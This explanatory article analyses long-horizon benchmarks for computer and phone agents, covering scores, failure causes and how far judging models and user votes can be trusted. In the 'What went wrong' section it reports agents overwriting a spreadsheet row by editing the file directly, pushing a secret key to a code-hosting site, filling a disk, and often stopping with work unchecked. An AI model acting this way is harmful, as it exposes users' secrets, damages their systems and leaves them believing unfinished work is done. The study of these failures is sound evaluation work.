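The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned an average partial score of 54.8%. It could send several actions at once, but the table shows results for models limited to one action at a time. Yuan and colleagues quote the OSWorld-Verified score for Opus 4.8, and the other scores come from the official list.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
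|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score of the five on short tasks, but on long ones it earned almost twice as much partial credit as MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.7 Plus or Kimi K2.6. The gap of 19 to 20 points is about three standard errors even on cautious assumptions, so it is unlikely to be luck. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, which may have held it back, but MiniMax and Kimi had theirs on. A large lead on OSWorld-Verified may still help predict results on longer work, since Opus 4.8 came first on both short and long tasks, but a difference of two or three points is almost no help in predicting which model will do better on an hour's work.

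The full-completion scores are less precise. With 108 tasks, Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% has a standard error of 3.9 points, so its lead over GPT-5.5, which completed 13.0%, could be due to chance.

These results are from June 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page tracks the public leaderboard and charts only full completions. In September, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an account of a talk by Yuan, still reported that agents fail four out of five tasks, but it relied on the June results. Snorkel AI had supported the benchmark with a grant.

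Long tasks are also expensive to test. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or around $7,800 for a full run and about $350 for each task it fully completed. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task, or just under $200 for each one it fully completed.

### How an agent scored 76% and failed

In one task, an agent has to claim back a user's costs for attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The reimbursement policy is open in LibreOffice Writer, the receipts are in the user's email inbox, and the claim form is on an imitation of Oracle's expense system. Yuan and colleagues describe an attempt that took 493 of the 500 steps allowed.

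The agent first read the policy, which gives an account code for each kind of expense, and then opened the receipts. The receipt for a four-night Airbnb stay lists $1,846.00 for the nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes, so the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. The instruction did not include the user's employee number or cost centre, but the agent found both in an earlier expense report. It checked the flights and accommodation against the bank account, wrote a Python script to assemble three supporting documents, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim.

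The agent's result had some errors in the location used for the daily allowance, and a few images were missing from the attachments. The agent earned 0.76 in partial credit, but the task counted as a failure.

Both numbers are reasonable. The agent had done most of the tedious work, and a user who knew what was wrong could probably fix the claim in minutes. But the agent had already submitted it, so the user might learn of the mistakes only when the finance office sent it back. Partial credit is a fair guide to how much work an agent saves someone who checks everything, but full completion is the better measure for someone who doesn't.

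### What went wrong

Agents often acted on outdated information. In a purchasing task, a manager posts budget rules in a team chat, then makes an exception for one item, and later raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have kept. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the row but missed a late approval.

Agents also failed when the screen changed between the screenshot and the click. On a travel site, for example, a pop-up moves around the screen, so an agent can aim correctly at the close button in its screenshot and still miss. In an engineering task, an agent had to rebuild a bracket from a drawing. Its part looked plausible but had the wrong geometry, and it scored 0.35.

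Many agents also stopped too soon. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in 432 runs by four models, and people checked the labels. Between 75% and 83% of each model's runs ended with important work undone or unchecked. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. More steps would not have helped GPT-5.5, which ran short of steps or time in only one of its 108 runs. Opus 4.7 ran short in 26 runs.

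A few agents caused harm that the task score may not show, which Yuan and colleagues report separately. One pushed a secret key to a code-hosting site along with a project. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio when about 398 MB was free.

### Why the scores drop

The simplest explanation is that errors add up. An agent that must get *n* independent stretches of work right succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is its chance of getting each one right. The median OSWorld 2.0 task is about as long as 48 original OSWorld tasks. Opus 4.8 succeeds on 83.5% of the original tasks, so its predicted success rate on a task of that length is 0.835⁴⁸, or 0.02%. The original benchmark contains defective tasks, but even if the agent's true success rate on short tasks were 93%, the prediction would be only 3%. Opus 4.8 actually scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which would require a success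 rate of 96.8% on each stretch.

Simple compounding predicts a bigger drop than the one observed. Much of a long job is routine, such as opening the next email, and agents can correct some of their mistakes. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and an agent that finds some easy will do better on average than compounding predicts.

Results by length point the same way. The table shows the share of tasks that two models fully completed.

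| Time a person needs | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Success hardly changes with length until tasks take more than two and a quarter hours, although by the formula an agent that completes 24% of tasks of one length should complete only about 1% of tasks three times as long. The 0% success rates on the longest tasks are based on only 17 tasks, and an agent with a 15% chance on each would fail them all about 6% of the time. Length probably matters for the longest tasks, but most of the drop from OSWorld's roughly 80% already appears on tasks of under 45 minutes.

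*OS-Marathon* (2026) isolates the effect of length better by using long desktop tasks that repeat the same kind of work. If an agent can process one receipt but not fifty similar ones, new kinds of difficulty can't be the main reason it fails.

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are different as well as longer. Of those that a person could finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents (the models' average partial score was below 0.3) and only 11% were easy (an average above 0.7). This group has at most 18 tasks, but the result suggests that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a desktop task is for an agent.

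The tasks' most unusual features can't explain much of GPT-5.5's low overall score. Only 10 tasks change their requirements midway, 6 have a screen that keeps moving, and 6 require the agent to ask the user something. GPT-5.5 fully completed 30% of the changing tasks and half of those with a moving screen, well above its overall rate. It sometimes took a shortcut, such as passing a browser game by running a script that read the picture and pressed the keys.

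Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest when they have to find and keep track of information that isn't in front of them. Their raw scores don't clearly support this. Opus 4.7 received 50.4% partial credit on tasks that depend on unstated information, slightly more than its overall average, but only about 44% on tasks that need visual precision or media editing. The conclusion rests mainly on a separate reading of each run to see where the agent got stuck. This is more direct evidence than scores grouped by task label, since an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the label, but it depends more on judgment.

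Strict scoring accounts for part of the drop, because one wrong field out of 27 fails a task. But most failures fell well short of passing. Opus 4.8 earned full marks on 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% across all of them, so it must have averaged only about 43% on the tasks it failed. Lowering the pass mark to 90%, for example, would therefore raise the success rate by less than the gap between the two headline figures suggests.

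Some failures may also be due to grading errors. In a visa task, Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked for a new one and submitted the application correctly. It still lost marks because of the way the grader compared the result. Of Opus 4.7's 108 runs, 43 are labelled as having a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded result. Most of these runs probably had other faults too. Even if all 43 had deserved to pass, its success rate would have been about 54%, far below its scores on short tasks.

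Finally, the short-task scores may overstate general ability. Developers have had since 2024 to train on OSWorld's programs and similar tasks, while OSWorld 2.0 was new when these models were tested on it. MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Kimi K2.6 score well on the familiar tasks and poorly on the new ones, as one would expect from such training. One would also expect this pattern if the Claude models are simply better at long jobs, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

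The best explanation for failures on long tasks combines three factors. Long tasks require an agent to gather many details and get all of them right, which is a different skill from finding the correct menu. Strict scoring turns small mistakes into failures, and length itself adds to the difficulty of the longest tasks.

### GTA's longer tasks

Wang and colleagues found a similar drop when they added longer tasks to GTA in April 2026. These tasks, called GTA-Workflow, require finished pieces of work in areas such as data analysis, teaching, planning and marketing. The best models succeeded on 14.39% of them, compared with under 50% of GTA's original short tasks.

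A marketing plan can't be graded against a list of required phrases, so the benchmark divides each objective into smaller and smaller goals until each can be checked. A plan for a school trip, for example, might be divided into a timetable and a budget, and the budget into transport, tickets and a correct total. This can show which part of a plan failed. But somebody has to decide how to divide the objective, and a plan that is good in a way nobody foresaw may lose marks.

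Agentic frameworks such as Manus and OpenClaw completed substantially more workflows than models in the standard harness. Better planning may explain some of this, but the conditions also differ. The sample configuration in Wang and colleagues' documentation stops an agent after 10 turns, whereas outside products can work in their own way and submit only the final result. If the official runs used that limit, some models may have failed because they ran out of turns.

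Agents also improved when they received feedback based on the checkpoints. This shows that they could fix some mistakes once they knew about them, but users don't normally have checkpoints from which to give such feedback.

### Everyday phone apps

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 350 tasks in 94 popular commercial apps of the kind that AndroidWorld leaves out, including the video editor CapCut and the Chinese social networks Douyin and rednote. The agents used real phones, with limits of 60 steps and 40 minutes.

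Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 62.0%. Small models trained to operate phones did much worse. The reasoning version of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 19.0% and MAI-UI-8B scored 9.7%. In outside tests on AndroidWorld, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B had scored 66.4% and MAI-UI-8B 51.7%. The tasks, apps, language and grader all differed from AndroidWorld's, so task length is only one possible cause of the drop. According to Sui and colleagues, the larger general models were better at recovering from slow pages and unexpected pop-ups, while the phone models often continued with a wrong approach or repeated the same steps.

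Every model scored lower on more complicated requests. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 69.4% of tasks with up to two constraints and 58.0% of those with three or more. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 63.0% of tasks in one app and 41.9% of tasks across several. Sui and colleagues attribute this drop to the time limit, because the model took an average of 30 seconds per step. But 60 steps at that speed take 30 minutes, so the limit can have stopped only sessions slower than average.

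The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier edition, also called AndroidDaily, with 235 complete tasks instead of 350, so scores from the two editions are not comparable.

*AndroidLens* (2025) tests agents on longer chains of actions on phones and measures the share of milestones they reach. It reports that memory strongly affects performance on long tasks, because an agent that forgets what it has done can't tell how much is left.

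### How far to trust a judging model

Commercial apps hide their data, so AndroidDaily uses a model to judge the agent's work from screenshots. Each task has written guidelines that list what the agent must do, how good the result must be, and what it must avoid, such as making a payment that the user only wanted to preview. The model collects evidence from every step before giving a verdict, because a price or a chosen option may appear only briefly.

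Sui and colleagues compared its verdicts with carefully reviewed human ones for 879 sessions. They agreed on 87.37%.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| People passed | 188 | 25 |
| People failed | 86 | 580 |

Most attempts were unsuccessful, so a judge that failed every session would have agreed with people 76% of the time, which makes the model's agreement with them less impressive. Nearly a third of the sessions that the model passed were really failures. The model put the success rate at 31%, while people put it at 24%.

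These errors probably affect agents differently. The judge passed 13% of failed sessions overall, but MAI-UI-8B's total score was only 9.7%, so its false-pass rate must have been lower. Weak agents tend to fail in obvious ways, whereas a strong one may do nearly everything right and choose the wrong item. The judge runs on Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini models came first and second. The published error counts are not broken down by agent, so they can't rule out a bias towards Gemini. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-4o as the judge's model raised the number of false passes from 86 to 279.

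Judging sessions is hard for people too. Five non-experts who had the guidelines agreed with the reviewed verdicts on 56% to 67% of 100 ambiguous sessions, compared with 73% for the judge.

OSWorld 2.0 depends much less on a judging model, which decides 11.5% of the marks. The model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement. In a test on 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 98.5% of these questions, and GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting agreed on 93.0%.

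Even small error rates in judging matter when one missed checkpoint fails the task. If an agent does everything correctly on a task with three model-judged checkpoints, a judge that is wrong 1.5% of the time would fail the agent in about 4% of cases, and one that is wrong 7% of the time would fail it in about 20%.

Scores from different judges are not fully comparable. Yuan and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen 3.7 Plus as the agent, the judge and the simulated user. That harness can also run commands directly, unlike most of the official baselines.

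### Whether benchmark rankings match users' preferences

Another way to test a benchmark is to let people choose the tasks. In *Computer Agent Arena*, a user gives an instruction to two anonymous agents, watches both carry it out on identical computers, and votes for the better one. A statistical model then ranks the agents from these votes, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

A ranking of 12 agents based on 2,201 user votes differed greatly from those of fixed benchmarks, and some agents that had scored lower on the benchmarks came out ahead. Users cared most about correctness. Between agents that completed similar amounts of work, they preferred the one that communicated with them and corrected its own mistakes, neither of which counts toward a pass-or-fail score.

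Each agent took part in about 370 comparisons on average, with only about 33 votes for each possible pair. That is enough to separate good agents from poor ones, but not to determine the order of every two agents ranked next to each other.

The votes are also imperfect. AndroidDaily's non-experts often missed the small errors that decide whether a task succeeded, and users who watch two agents at once may miss them too. An agent that explains itself well could win votes for work with a wrong figure in it. A carefully checked benchmark is better evidence than the arena of which agent gets the details right, though the arena is better evidence of which one people like to work with.
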